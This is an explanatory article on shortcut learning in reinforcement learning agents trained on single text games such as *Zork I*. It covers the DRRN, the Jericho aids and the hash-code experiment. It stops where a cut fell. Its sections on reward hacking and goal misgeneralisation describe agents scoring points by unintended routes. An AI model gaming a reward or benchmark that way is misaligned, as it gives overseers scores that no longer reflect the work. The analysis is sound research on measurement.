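# Shortcut Learning and Benchmark Gaming in Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained on Single Text Games

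## Text games, the agents trained on them, and what a shortcut is

A text game is a computer game in which the player reads descriptions of a simulated world and acts by typing short commands. The genre, also called interactive fiction, flourished in the 1980s, when the company Infocom published *Zork I* and its successors. Since about 2015, AI researchers have used text games to train and test software agents, mostly by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. An agent that plays one game thousands of times and is scored on that same game can do well by methods that have little to do with what the words mean. Researchers call these methods shortcuts. Because of them, a high score is often not the evidence of reading that researchers hoped it would be.

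### A few turns of *Zork I*

*Zork I* opens in a field west of a white house with a boarded front door and a small mailbox. *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) includes a transcript of a trained agent playing from there. The agent opens the mailbox, takes a leaflet, walks round the house to a window that is ajar, opens it and climbs into the kitchen, which earns 10 points. In the living room it pushes a rug aside, opens the trap door under it, picks up a sword and a lantern and goes down, which earns another 25 points. The cellar is pitch black, and the game displays a warning about a monster called a grue. The agent turns on the lantern. It now has 35 of the game's 350 points. *How To Avoid Being Eaten By a Grue* (2020) explains that players earn points by collecting treasures and by passing milestones on the way to them.

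A person gets through these turns using ordinary knowledge, such as that mailboxes hold letters and lanterns are for dark places. Narasimhan, Kulkarni and Barzilay (2015), in *Language Understanding for Text-based Games using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued for using such games to test language understanding. The player cannot see the state of the world directly and must understand the text to act. They built a small house with four rooms, a vocabulary of 84 words and deliberately misleading quests. One quest reads "Not you are sleepy now but you are hungry now", which means the agent should go to the kitchen and eat the apple. An agent that registered which words occurred, but not their order, completed about 46% of the quests. An agent with an LSTM, a neural network that processes words in sequence, completed all of them after about 50 rounds of training.

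That is good evidence that word order mattered in this house, where the designers wrote the sentences so that it would. It is weaker evidence of understanding, because the house had twelve different quest descriptions, and a network can learn to tell twelve sentences apart without understanding any of them. In a larger world with text by professional game developers, an agent that used only pairs of neighbouring words completed 97% of the quests, while the LSTM completed 96% but in fewer steps. Training and testing also took place in the same world, except in one trial with a rearranged map, where a new agent learned almost 20 rounds faster with the text encoder from the old house.

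### The game as a decision process

Formally, a text game is a partially observable Markov decision process, meaning that its state changes in response to actions and the player sees only part of that state. Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) write it as $(S, T, A, O, R, \gamma)$ in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*.

- $S$ is the set of states. A state $s$ covers everything the game engine keeps track of, such as the player's location, the contents of the mailbox and whether the trap door is open.
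- $A$ is the set of actions, here typed commands.
- $T$ is the transition function. It gives the next state, $s' = T(s,a)$, or a probability for each possible next state where the game involves chance.
- $O$ is the set of observations, here the texts that the game displays.
- $R$ is the reward function, $r = R(s,a)$. The reward is normally the change in score. *Comprehensible Context-driven Text Game Playing* (2019) gives the example of an egg in a tree in *Zork*: taking it lifts the score from 0 to 5, so the reward for that command is 5.
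- $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

This definition doesn't require the observations to be language. Yao and colleagues point out that text can identify the situation, as a room number would, and can also give clues about $T$ and $R$. Someone who reads that they are standing on a cliff can predict what "jump" will do, while an agent that uses the text only as an identifier has to jump at least once to find out. After that, both avoid jumping, and we can no longer tell them apart by score. This causes much of the trouble with single-game training, because the agent can try the jump any number of times.

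### Q-learning and the DRRN

Most of the agents in question learn by Q-learning. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward that follows if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and plays well afterwards. After each step the agent moves its estimate a little towards what it has just observed:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \eta\left[r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1},a) - Q(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

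The bracketed term is the reward just received, plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the old estimate. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. Since the state is hidden, a text-game agent uses the observation $o$ instead.

The *Zork I* transcript lists the agent's Q-values, so the result of this rule is visible in it:

| Command | Q-value | Points received |
|---|---|---|
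| open mailbox | 15.78 | 0 |
| take leaflet | 17.54 | 0 |
| south | 19.56 | 0 |
| east | 22.05 | 0 |
| open window | 25.55 | 0 |
| west (into the kitchen) | 28.65 | 10 |
| west (into the living room) | 21.32 | 0 |
| push rug | 23.47 | 0 |
| open cover (the trap door) | 26.00 | 0 |
| take all | 28.88 | 0 |
| down (into the cellar) | 31.94 | 25 |
| turn on lantern | 7.35 | 0 |

When a command earns no points, its value is about nine-tenths of the next command's value, as expected from the rule with a discount near 0.9. The points for the kitchen and the cellar have raised the values of earlier commands, back to those at the mailbox. The values drop sharply below ground because the agent has found few points there.

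The leaflet brings no points, and walking south at once would reach the same window two commands sooner, yet the agent values "south" at the start at only 12.68. A plausible reason is that most of its successful episodes went by way of the mailbox, so its estimates are more accurate along that route than off it.

The agent in the transcript is a Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network, or DRRN, which He, Chen and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space*. A standard deep Q-network has one output for each action, which does not suit a game whose sensible commands change at every step. The DRRN instead takes a list of candidate commands and scores them one at a time. An encoder $f_o$ turns the observation into a vector of numbers, and a separate encoder $f_a$ does the same for a command. A further network $g$ turns the two vectors into a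 single Q-value. In the version that Yao and colleagues use:

$$Q(o,a) = g\big(\mathrm{concat}(f_o(o),\, f_a(a))\big)$$

Here both encoders are GRUs, networks that process a text word by word. (The original DRRN used word counts, and mostly a simple inner product in place of $g$.) During play the agent draws a command at random, with higher values getting higher probability:

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \frac{\exp Q(o,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q(o,a')}$$

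For the four commands available at the start of *Zork I*, this formula gives "open mailbox" a probability of about 82%. The agent learns by storing its past steps in a memory, sampling from them, and adjusting all its weights, including the encoders', to reduce the square of the bracketed term in the update rule. The network's representations of words are therefore trained only to predict points.

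To guard against shortcuts, He and colleagues shuffled the list of actions at every step, so that the agent could not learn to pick, say, the second item. They also asked two people to paraphrase the actions in one game, *Machine of Death*, and tested an agent trained on the original wording. Its average reward fell only from 11.2 to 10.5, and they concluded that the model was extracting meaning and not just memorising strings. The test rules out a lookup table of command strings. But they left the descriptions of the situations unchanged, and some paraphrases kept the key words. For example, "Look up" became "Turn up and look". Overlap in vocabulary could account for a good part of the result.

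### Jericho and its aids

Researchers usually test text-game agents in Jericho, an open-source interface that Hausknecht and colleagues released in 2019. It connects learning agents to human-written games, including *Zork I*, and uses each game's own score as the reward. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) still uses Jericho, running language models on 54 of its games. Even the strongest models earn less than 25% of the available points within 100 steps.

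Jericho also offers aids, which its makers call handicaps. The biggest is the valid-action list, which contains the commands that would change something at the current step. *Zork I* has 237 command templates (such as "put _ in _") and a 697-word vocabulary, which make about 115 million possible commands, nearly all useless. To build the list, Jericho saves the game, fills each template with the objects at hand, tries the command, checks whether the engine's internal record of objects and places has changed, and restores the saved game. At the start of *Zork I*, the list gave the agent in the transcript four commands to choose from. The DRRN depends on this list, which makes high scores much easier to reach.

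Saving and restoring also lets the DRRN get a description of the room and of what it is carrying at every step without using up moves. It issues "look" and "inventory", keeps the replies as extra text, and returns to the saved position. Researchers can also fix the random seed, the number that determines all chance events, so that every episode unfolds identically if the agent types the same commands. Hausknecht and colleagues set no seed in their own experiments, while Yao and colleagues fixed one for each game in their main runs.

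In the original Jericho experiments, an episode ended after 100 valid steps, or earlier if the game ended. The final score is the average over the last hundred episodes of training, and the normalised score is that average divided by the game's maximum score. The DRRN's normalised score averaged 10.7% across the games tested, compared with 1.8% for an agent that typed random simple commands. The DRRN's final score on *Zork I* was 32.6 points.

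The agent trains on one game and is scored on its final training episodes. In most of machine learning, this would amount to testing on the training data. Hausknecht and colleagues acknowledged that this falls short of general game playing, and proposed training on one set of games and testing on another.

### What counts as a shortcut

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Their toy example is a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network does well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy falls to chance when the shapes change position. It had learned to use location,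 whereas a person would have used shape, and both rules fit the training pictures equally well.

In text games, a shortcut is a decision rule that scores well under the training conditions but fails when they change in ways the intended skill could handle. An example is the rule "When exactly this paragraph appears, type *open trap*." If someone rewords the paragraph, the rule no longer applies, although a reader would still open the trap door. Yao and colleagues found that an agent given random codes in place of all words scored about as well as one given the text.

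The definition depends on which solution is "intended", and Geirhos and colleagues concede that this varies with the observer. A memorised table of paragraphs and commands is a good solution for someone who wants only points in *Zork I*. It becomes a shortcut when someone offers the score as evidence of language understanding.

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) measured how reliable a cue must be before an agent learns to depend on it. It studied language models trained by reinforcement learning to use tools such as search. The models learned to pick a tool because of a superficial cue in the prompt, and this habit largely disappeared once the correlation between cue and task fell below about 80%. Those agents are very different from a DRRN, so the threshold may not carry over. Still, in a single game with a fixed seed, the correct command for a given paragraph is almost always the same, so the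 paragraph is a nearly perfect cue.

### Related failures

**Overfitting**, in the ordinary sense, means that a rule works on the training examples but fails on new examples of the same kind. In *Zork I*, for example, a thief appears at random. An agent trained with one fixed seed might learn a sequence of commands that works only because the thief always appears at the same moments, and that sequence would fail with a new seed. The rule about the exact paragraph would still work with a new seed, because the paragraph would be unchanged, and would fail only if the paragraph were reworded. This distinction is easy to miss in single-game scores because the usual procedure tests for neither kind of failure.

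**Reward hacking** is earning the specified reward through behaviour the designers did not want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe it as a gap between a proxy reward, which the agent optimises, and a true reward, which stands for what people want. A proxy is unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. They show that this condition is extremely strict, since over all stochastic policies, two genuinely different reward functions can meet it only if one of them is constant. A game's score is such a proxy. Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *TextQuests*, note that Infocom's point systems often reward exploration or replaying instead of progress in the story, so an agent could gather points from side rooms without advancing the plot. This differs from a failure to read, because the agent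 might understand every word while doing it.

These categories overlap. Geirhos and colleagues count reward hacking as a form of shortcut learning. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish exploiting a flawed reward from exploiting a bug or gap in the environment, but acknowledge that the line between them is blurry. In practice, the two differ in how they are fixed, with a new reward in the first case and a patch to the environment in the second.

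**Goal misgeneralisation** is the competent pursuit of the wrong goal. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), in which an agent learns to collect a coin that always lies at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent still dodges every obstacle, runs to the right-hand end and mostly ignores the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the system must be capable of reaching the intended goal in the new setting. A text-game equivalent would be an agent trained on many houses in which the treasure is always in the cellar. In a house with the treasure in the attic, it would still find the lantern, unlock the right doors, go to the cellar and stay there. An agent trained on one game rarely becomes that competent. Langosco and colleagues observe that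 without varied training environments, agents tend to memorise simple action sequences, which fail when the environment changes.

**Contamination** is the presence of a test's content or solutions in a model's training data. *Zork I* is over forty years old, and a language model that has memorized a walkthrough could type the right commands without working anything out from the screen. A DRRN starts from random weights, which contain no walkthrough, so contamination became a concern only when language models began to play. It is hard to rule out because, as Cui and colleagues remark, nobody can directly audit what a model has retained from pre-training.

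### Two senses of benchmark gaming

People use "benchmark gaming" to mean two things. One is an agent exploiting the environment through any of the routes above. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the researchers may be slow to notice.

In the other sense, researchers or companies choose a set-up or a way of reporting that raises the score. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) uses the term for strategic actions that improve a particular model's place on a leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some companies could privately test many variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, and publish only the best. In simulation, choosing the best of ten variants added about 100 points to the top score.

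Text-game researchers have the same kind of latitude on a smaller scale. *What can you do with a rock?* (2017) reported peak performance, the best score in any round of training. Yao and colleagues report both the final score and the maximum, which can differ widely. On *Zork III*, which has 7 points to win, their DRRN had a final score of 0.4 and a maximum of 4.5. Tuning also varies between papers. Hausknecht and colleagues tuned their settings on *Zork I* and kept them for every other game, whereas *Multi-Stage Episodic Control for Strategic Exploration in Text Games* (2022) presents results for its best model with one coefficient tuned separately for each game. Cui and colleagues complain that some popular benchmarks include privileged information in the prompt or simplify the task, which makes scores on similar games inconsistent across benchmarks.

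The same agent can score very differently on the same game. On *Detective*, one of the easiest Jericho games, the DRRN scored 197.8 in tests by Hausknecht and colleagues and 290 in tests by Yao and colleagues. The fixed seed probably doesn't explain the gap, because *Detective* has no marked element of chance, so other differences between the two set-ups must matter a good deal.

The choices made in these text-game papers determine which shortcuts the agent can use. For example, fixing the seed makes results easier to reproduce, but it also makes a memorised sequence of commands work every time. These choices were not hidden, and "gaming" is too harsh a word for most of the papers.

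## An agent that plays with the words replaced by random codes

An agent that uses each text only as a label should do about as well with any other set of labels. Yao and colleagues tested this in 2021 by training the DRRN on human-written games in the usual way, then training a second agent with every observation and command replaced by a random vector. The same text always got the same vector, but nothing in the vector reflected the words. The second agent scored about as well as the first.

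### Four versions of one agent

The experiment used 12 games from Jericho and left out games in which the DRRN cannot score. Each agent trained on a single game for 100,000 steps, with eight copies of the game running in parallel, and chose its commands from the valid-action list. Yao and colleagues ran each agent on each game three times and averaged the scores.

The baseline was the ordinary DRRN, which gets the full text.

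A location-only version of the agent sees just the name of its current location instead of the full observation, but still gets the commands in English. In *Zork I*, it sees "Living Room" both before and after it moves the rug. This version tested how much the commands reveal by themselves. If "unlock box" is on the list of commands, there must be a locked box nearby, and "pick gold" is probably a good move in any room.

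The hash agent gets no words at all. A hash function $h$ turns a text into an integer, and a pseudo-random generator $G$ takes that integer as its seed and draws a vector of $d$ numbers from a normal distribution. With $L$ for the set of all texts:

$$h: L \to \mathbb{Z}, \qquad G: \mathbb{Z} \to \mathbb{R}^d, \qquad \hat f(x) = G(h(x))$$

The command "move rug", for example, might become the code 0x3a04, which then fixes a vector. The Q-value has the same form as before, with $\hat f$ in place of both encoders:

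$$Q^{\text{hash}}(o,a) = g\big(\mathrm{concat}(\hat f(o),\, \hat f(a))\big)$$

Training updates only $g$, and the encoder $\hat f$ stays fixed. Changing one word in a paragraph produces an unrelated vector, so the agent cannot tell that both versions describe the same room.

The agent can still tell when two texts are identical. "North" has the same code in every room, so the agent can learn that some commands are generally worth trying. It can also recognise any situation it has been in before, as long as the game's description is exactly the same.

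The last version goes the other way and tries to put more meaning into the vectors. Yao and colleagues added a task, inverse dynamics, in which the agent has to work out which command led from one observation to the next. Microsoft Research, in a blog post about the work, gives the example of a player who stands at the foot of a tall tree and then sits on a large branch. The command in between was probably "climb tree". A small network $g_{\text{inv}}$ combines the encodings of the two observations, and a decoder writes out the command word by word. The loss is

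$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} = -\log p\big(a \mid g_{\text{inv}}(\mathrm{concat}(f_o(o),\, f_o(o')))\big)$$

where $o'$ is the next observation and $p$ is the probability that the decoder gives to the true command. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as it falls. A companion term makes the decoder recover each command from its own encoding:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dec}} = -\log p\big(a \mid f_a(a)\big)$$

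Training minimises the usual Q-learning loss plus these two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{TD}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$$

The agent also receives $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}$ as a bonus reward, which draws it towards parts of the game where it is still bad at this task. That complicates the comparison, because this version both explores and encodes text differently, and none of the four versions has the bonus without the decoding.

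### The scores

Each cell below gives the final score and then the maximum score, both averaged over the three runs. The bottom row gives the average of the normalised scores.

| Game (points available) | Ordinary DRRN | Location only | Hash codes | Inverse dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balances (51) | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Deephome (300) | 57 / 66 | 8.5 / 27 | 58 / 67 | 57.6 / 67 |
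| Detective (360) | 290 / 337 | 86.3 / 350 | 290 / 317 | 290 / 323 |
| Dragon (25) | −5.0 / 6 | −5.4 / 3 | −5.0 / 7 | −2.7 / 8 |
| Enchanter (400) | 20 / 20 | 20 / 40 | 20 / 30 | 20 / 30 |
| Inhumane (90) | 21.1 / 45 | 12.4 / 40 | 21.9 / 45 | 19.6 / 45 |
| Library (30) | 15.7 / 21 | 12.8 / 21 | 17 / 21 | 16.2 / 21 |
| Ludicorp (150) | 12.7 / 23 | 11.6 / 21 | 14.8 / 23 | 13.5 / 23 |
| Omniquest (50) | 4.9 / 5 | 4.9 / 5 | 4.9 / 5 | 5.3 / 10 |
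| Pentari (70) | 26.5 / 45 | 21.7 / 45 | 51.9 / 60 | 37.2 / 50 |
| Zork I (350) | 39.4 / 53 | 29 / 46 | 35.5 / 50 | 43.1 / 87 |
| Zork III (7) | 0.4 / 4.5 | 0.0 / 4 | 0.4 / 4 | 0.4 / 4 |
| Average, normalised | .21 / .38 | .12 / .35 | .25 / .39 | .23 / .40 |

The hash agent has the highest average final score. It finishes below the ordinary DRRN only in *Zork I* and ties with it in six games. Microsoft Research counts three games in which the hash agent is ahead. It is ahead in five by the averages above, but by a point or less in *Deephome* and *Inhumane*.

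Most of the hash agent's lead over the ordinary DRRN comes from a single game. In *Pentari* it leads by 25.4 points out of 70, or 0.363 in normalised terms. The differences over all twelve games add up to 0.421, so *Pentari* accounts for about six-sevenths of the lead. Without *Pentari*, the hash agent averages 0.201 and the ordinary DRRN 0.196, a difference too small to mean anything with three runs per game. It is therefore safer to say that the hash agent matches the ordinary DRRN than that it beats it, and a match is enough for the argument.

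The result on *Pentari* is still odd. Yao and colleagues suggest that the hash agent is better at memorising good play once it has found it. But its maximum score there is also higher, 60 against 45, so it must have found better play too.

The location-only agent did much worse, and about half of its shortfall comes from *Detective*. Its best episodes in that game averaged 350 of the 360 points, more than any other version's, but its final score was 86.3, so it found a nearly perfect line of play and could not repeat it. The likely reason is that two moments in the same room can call for different commands. An agent given only the room's name has to assign a command the same value at both moments. The hash agent doesn't have this problem, because a change in the description changes the code. The two results suggest that the DRRN needs the details of the text to tell situations apart, and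 that codes provide them as well as words do.

With inverse dynamics, the average final score was 0.23, and more than half of the gain over the ordinary DRRN again came from *Pentari*. On *Zork I*, the best episodes of the three runs reached 54, 94 and 113 points, whereas no run of any other version got past 55. According to Microsoft Research, this agent found its way through a maze of "twisty little passages, all alike", took a coin there for 10 points, and went through the Cyclops Room to the Treasure Room for another 25. Such episodes must have been uncommon, since the final score was only 43.1. Better use of language may have helped, but the bonus for exploring could explain the result by itself.

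Yao and colleagues then repeated the test with a random seed that changed between episodes instead of staying fixed, running each game once. The ordinary DRRN, the hash agent and the inverse-dynamics agent all averaged around 17%. So the hash agent still matched the ordinary DRRN under some randomness, including occasional rewording of the game's messages. Rewording ought to hurt an agent that treats every new wording as a new situation, but presumably there were few enough rewordings to memorise one by one.

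This repeat is weak evidence, though. Yao and colleagues attribute the drop to 17% mainly to *Dragon*, *Zork I* and *Zork III*. The two *Zork* games together contribute less than two percentage points to each agent's original average, so they cannot account for most of the drop. Either the *Dragon* scores fell far below zero, or single runs differed considerably from the three-run averages.

### Why codes can work as well as sentences

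Yao and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The first is that a fixed representation makes Q-learning easier. In the ordinary DRRN, every update to the encoders changes the vectors of many sentences at once, so the network $g$ has to learn from inputs that keep changing. The second is that similar texts sometimes need very different values. For example, a long description that mentions a key object may differ by only a few words from one that does not.

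A made-up example, with numbers that do not come from the experiment, makes the second hypothesis concrete. Suppose the agent is at the top of some dark cellar stairs. Going down is worth +10 if it is carrying a lamp and −10 if it is not, and the two observations are otherwise the same. Let the unit vectors $u$ and $v$ stand for the observations with and without the lamp, and let a linear layer with weights $w$ compute the value of going down. It has to satisfy

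$$w \cdot u = 10, \qquad w \cdot v = -10$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $w \cdot (u - v) = 20$. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so

$$\lVert w \rVert \;\ge\; \frac{20}{\lVert u - v \rVert} \;=\; \frac{20}{\sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta}}$$

where $\cos\theta$ is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. An encoder that gives similar sentences similar vectors might produce a cosine of 0.98 here. The vectors are then only 0.2 apart, and the weights need a norm of 100. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other. With a cosine of 0, the distance is $\sqrt{2}$ and a norm of about 14 is enough.

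The smaller norm matters because the layer learns by gradient descent, which changes the weights in proportion to the error times the input. With a cosine of 0.98, an update that raises the value of $u$ by 1 also raises the value of $v$ by 0.98, although $v$ needs to go down. The two corrections nearly cancel, so the gap between the values closes about 50 times more slowly than it would with vectors at right angles. Large weights also make the values of other sentences more sensitive to small changes in their vectors. If a sentence's vector moves by 0.1, its value can change by up to 10 when the norm is 100, but only up to 1.4 when the norm is 14.

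This exaggerates the difficulty for a real DRRN, which is nonlinear and can train its encoders to move the two observations apart. But the DRRN has to learn to do that from the points alone, while the hash agent starts with the observations apart.

Codes are a drawback when the agent meets a new sentence. Suppose the game now describes the lamp as "a lantern made of brass" instead of "a brass lantern". An encoder that captured the meaning would put the new observation close to the old one, and the value of going down would carry over. The hash agent gets a vector unrelated to anything it has learned. With 100 dimensions and weights of norm 14, the layer's output would typically be within about 1.4 of zero, whether or not the lamp is there. The agent can't use the new sentence, so it has to go down the stairs to find out what happens. This matters little in single-game training, because the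 same sentences come back thousands of times.

People do worse as soon as a game loses its familiar meanings. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) had forty people play a simple platform game and another forty play the same game with its pictures redrawn as meaningless textures. The average number of key presses was about 3,000 for the original and 6,500 for the redrawn version. A reinforcement learning agent needed about 4 million actions for either version. It used the curiosity method from which Yao and colleagues took the idea of inverse dynamics. In a larger game, Dubey and colleagues hid every kind of visual clue about objects that they had studied, and the average playing time rose from 1.8 minutes to 20. Many players said they could solve it only by memorising it, as the hash agent has to do from the start.

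The four versions cannot show which of the two hypotheses is right, because the hash vectors are both fixed and far apart. A text encoder whose random weights are never trained could separate the hypotheses. Its vectors would also stay fixed, but similar sentences would still tend to have vectors that are close together.

### Does the ordinary DRRN ignore meaning?

The experiment shows that in these games, with this training and the valid-action list, an agent can reach the DRRN's scores without knowing what the words mean. One working example is enough to establish that, so the score is not evidence of reading. *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games*, a 2022 follow-up, also limits this conclusion to agents trained and tested on the same game.

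The ordinary DRRN might have reached the same score partly by using the meaning of the words. The hash agent is a separate agent that received only codes in their place, so its score does not show that the ordinary DRRN ignores meaning.

The same question had come up in work on natural language inference, where a model has to decide whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a model that never received the premise. On SNLI, a large data set for the task, it got 69.0% right, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common answer and 89.3% for the best full model of the time. It clearly beat the most common answer on six of the ten data sets they tried, so the hypotheses evidently contained clues to the answer.

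Many researchers concluded that full models were relying on the giveaways too. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, objected with a thought experiment. A person given only half of each problem has to use the giveaways, but someone given the whole problem may still learn to solve it properly. To test this, they took examples that a simpler model, such as one without the premise, had got right, and edited the context by hand so that the correct answer changed. A full model did well on most of the 600 edited examples, with accuracy between 75% and 90% for every kind of edit except changing "neither" to "supports", where it was 42%. So the model was using the context, though not always successfully. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) gives the general rule that a successful partial-input baseline "shows that a cue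 exists, not that models use ...".

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, explain why it would also fail to simply blank out part of the input to a model trained on all of it. The model was not trained on such inputs, so its answer may reflect only their unfamiliarity. The researchers instead replace part of the input, such as the premise, with the same part from another example and count how often the answer changes. Across ten data sets, the data mainly determined how much models relied on giveaways.

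This swap test would need changes to work for text games, because the hash agent would pass it. Changing a single word changes that agent's input completely, so it is extremely sensitive to the text without understanding any of it. A test for meaning would need two kinds of edits. If the text is reworded but its meaning stays the same, an agent that understands the text should choose the same command. If a change of as few words as possible alters the meaning, for instance by removing the lamp, the agent should choose differently where the lamp matters. He and colleagues made edits of the first kind when they paraphrased commands for the original DRRN. Yao and colleagues did not test their trained agents with either kind.

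They also ran two other tests that bear on the question. In one, they froze the encoders that each version had trained on *Zork I* and trained a new Q-network on *Zork III* for 10,000 steps. These are the two most similar games in Jericho. With the inverse-dynamics encoders, the agent scored about 1 point out of 7, more than the 0.4 or so that the best agents averaged after 100,000 steps from scratch. The hash agent has no trained encoder to carry over, so it was in effect starting from scratch, and it scored about 0.3. The ordinary DRRN's encoders did worse than that, so what they had learned from the text of *Zork I* was less useful in *Zork III* than random codes.

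This is the best evidence that the ordinary DRRN learned little general meaning, but it is not very strong, because the differences are fractions of a point and come from one pair of games. The differences could also have a more mundane cause than a lack of meaning. If the frozen encoders give many sentences in *Zork III* nearly the same vector, the new Q-network can't tell those situations apart, and the agent with codes will score higher because different texts always get different codes. That would fit Yao and colleagues' explanation that the encoders had overfitted to the points in *Zork I*. It would leave open whether the agent used any meaning while playing *Zork I*.

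The other test plotted each version's representations of states along a walkthrough of *Zork I*. It used t-SNE, a method that maps high-dimensional vectors to points on a plane and is designed to keep neighbours together. The first 30 states were very familiar from training, but the agents had never reached the last 170, which begin at a score of 157 points. The ordinary DRRN placed the unfamiliar states in a separate region, largely regardless of how similar their descriptions were to those of familiar states. With inverse dynamics, familiar and unfamiliar states mixed according to their similarity.

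The plot agrees with the transfer result, but it also shows that the ordinary DRRN's encoder kept some of the resemblance between texts. Yao and colleagues circled the states in the living room, and these were scattered at random only for the hash agent. Some separation of early and late states is reasonable, since a player who returns to the living room late in the game is carrying different things. Still, the ordinary DRRN probably learned little about language that would help it outside the part of the game it had already played. Whether it used any meaning inside that part is an open question.

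### When leaving out an input misleads

A model's failure when part of its input is removed can also be misleading. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows this with an artificial data set for language inference, in which the premise contains one code word and the hypothesis another. The two words together give away the answer, but neither does so alone. In the most extreme version, a model given only one of the sentences can do no better than chance, while a model given both can answer perfectly without understanding either. Someone who ran only the partial-input models would wrongly conclude that the data set had no shortcuts.

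The location-only agent could have misled researchers in this way. Its low scores show that place names and commands are not enough, and without the hash agent, researchers might have concluded that success requires reading the descriptions. The hash agent is a different kind of control from the hypothesis-only model. Its input omits the words and the similarities between texts but still identifies which text is on the screen.

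Results also depend on how the full agent trained. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, studied agents that follow written directions through images of real homes. In homes that were not in the training data, an agent without vision reached the goal 22.1% of the time, and the full agent only 19.6%. Both had trained by following the correct path whatever they themselves predicted. When the agents instead trained by following their own predictions, and so saw more of each home, the full agent reached the goal 21.8% of the time and the one without vision 13.9%. The images had been useful all along, but the first training method did not teach the agent to use them. Something similar may be true of the DRRN. The inverse-dynamics agent gets the same text as the ordinary one, and its encoders transfer better after training with an extra task. (Its wider exploration may also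 have given them more varied text to learn from.)

Much more capable systems can also score well when an input is left out. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions about images from six benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the public questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out questions, it did better than all the leading models they tested, and better than radiologists by more than 10% on average. As with the hash agent, this doesn't prove that the other models ignore the images, but it does mean that a high score on that benchmark is poor evidence that a model can read X-rays.

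### Single-game training since 2021

Yao and colleagues attributed their result to the usual set-up. Training and testing on the same game provides little text and mostly predictable rewards, and the valid-action list leaves few enough commands for an agent to memorise. They recommended removing the list and testing agents on games not used in training.

Researchers have continued to train the DRRN one game at a time. In *Multi-Agent Language Models*, Vaithilingam Sudhakar (2024) did so on ten Jericho games, but with commands proposed by a language model instead of the valid-action list. In one of the experiments in *Discrete Flow Matching for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Khan, Nahim and Ju (2026) kept the valid-action list and used 300,000 steps of play in each of ten games, running each agent once per game.

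None of the seven agents that Khan and colleagues compare is text-blind. Such a control would have been easy to add, because a single option in the code that Yao and colleagues released switches the agent from text to codes. The best score among the seven on *Zork I* is 35.0, from the DRRN, and the best on *Pentari* is 50.7, from an agent whose results Khan and colleagues took from earlier work. The hash agent had scored 35.5 and 51.9 on these games in 2021. The comparison is rough because the set-ups differ in episode length and in how they measure the score.

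## A second experiment: when the agent does need the words

*Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games*, a follow-up by Gu, Yao and colleagues (2022), narrows the conclusion of the 2021 experiment. The researchers gave an agent random codes in addition to the text, and it scored higher than the ordinary DRRN. When they removed the text and left only the codes, the average score fell by about two-fifths. The 2021 hash agent had lost nothing by playing without words, so the two results seem to conflict.

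### Identical text, different commands

Gu and colleagues were interested in what a player cannot see on the screen. For example, in their transcript of *Zork I*, the agent is in the maze, carrying only a lit lantern, and the game displays the same text on two consecutive turns. The agent is in a different room each time, but the two rooms have the same description. It goes west from the first room and southeast from the second, which takes it out of the maze and into the Cyclops Room. Neither an ordinary DRRN nor the 2021 hash agent can tell the two rooms apart.

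Sometimes the right move depends on earlier events. The living room can look the same before and after a trip underground, so the player can only tell from the history whether to go down. A player also needs to know where the lantern is before entering the cellar, and that information may have appeared several rooms earlier.

### Adding a code for the whole situation

The agent, DRRN-LoG (for "location graph"), extends the DRRN in four steps:

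1. It maps the neighbouring rooms. The program tries each direction, notes the name of the room it reaches, and restores the saved game. In the maze, the room next to the Cyclops Room gets a different list of neighbours from the room before it.
2. It keeps the latest description of every room visited so far. If the lantern was in the living room on the last visit, the record contains that.
3. It hashes the list of neighbours and the collected descriptions, which gives two random vectors.
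4. It appends these vectors to the output of the normal text encoders.

With $o$ for the game's latest message, $i$ for the inventory, $l$ for the room description, $N$ for the list of neighbours and $D$ for the collected descriptions, the network receives

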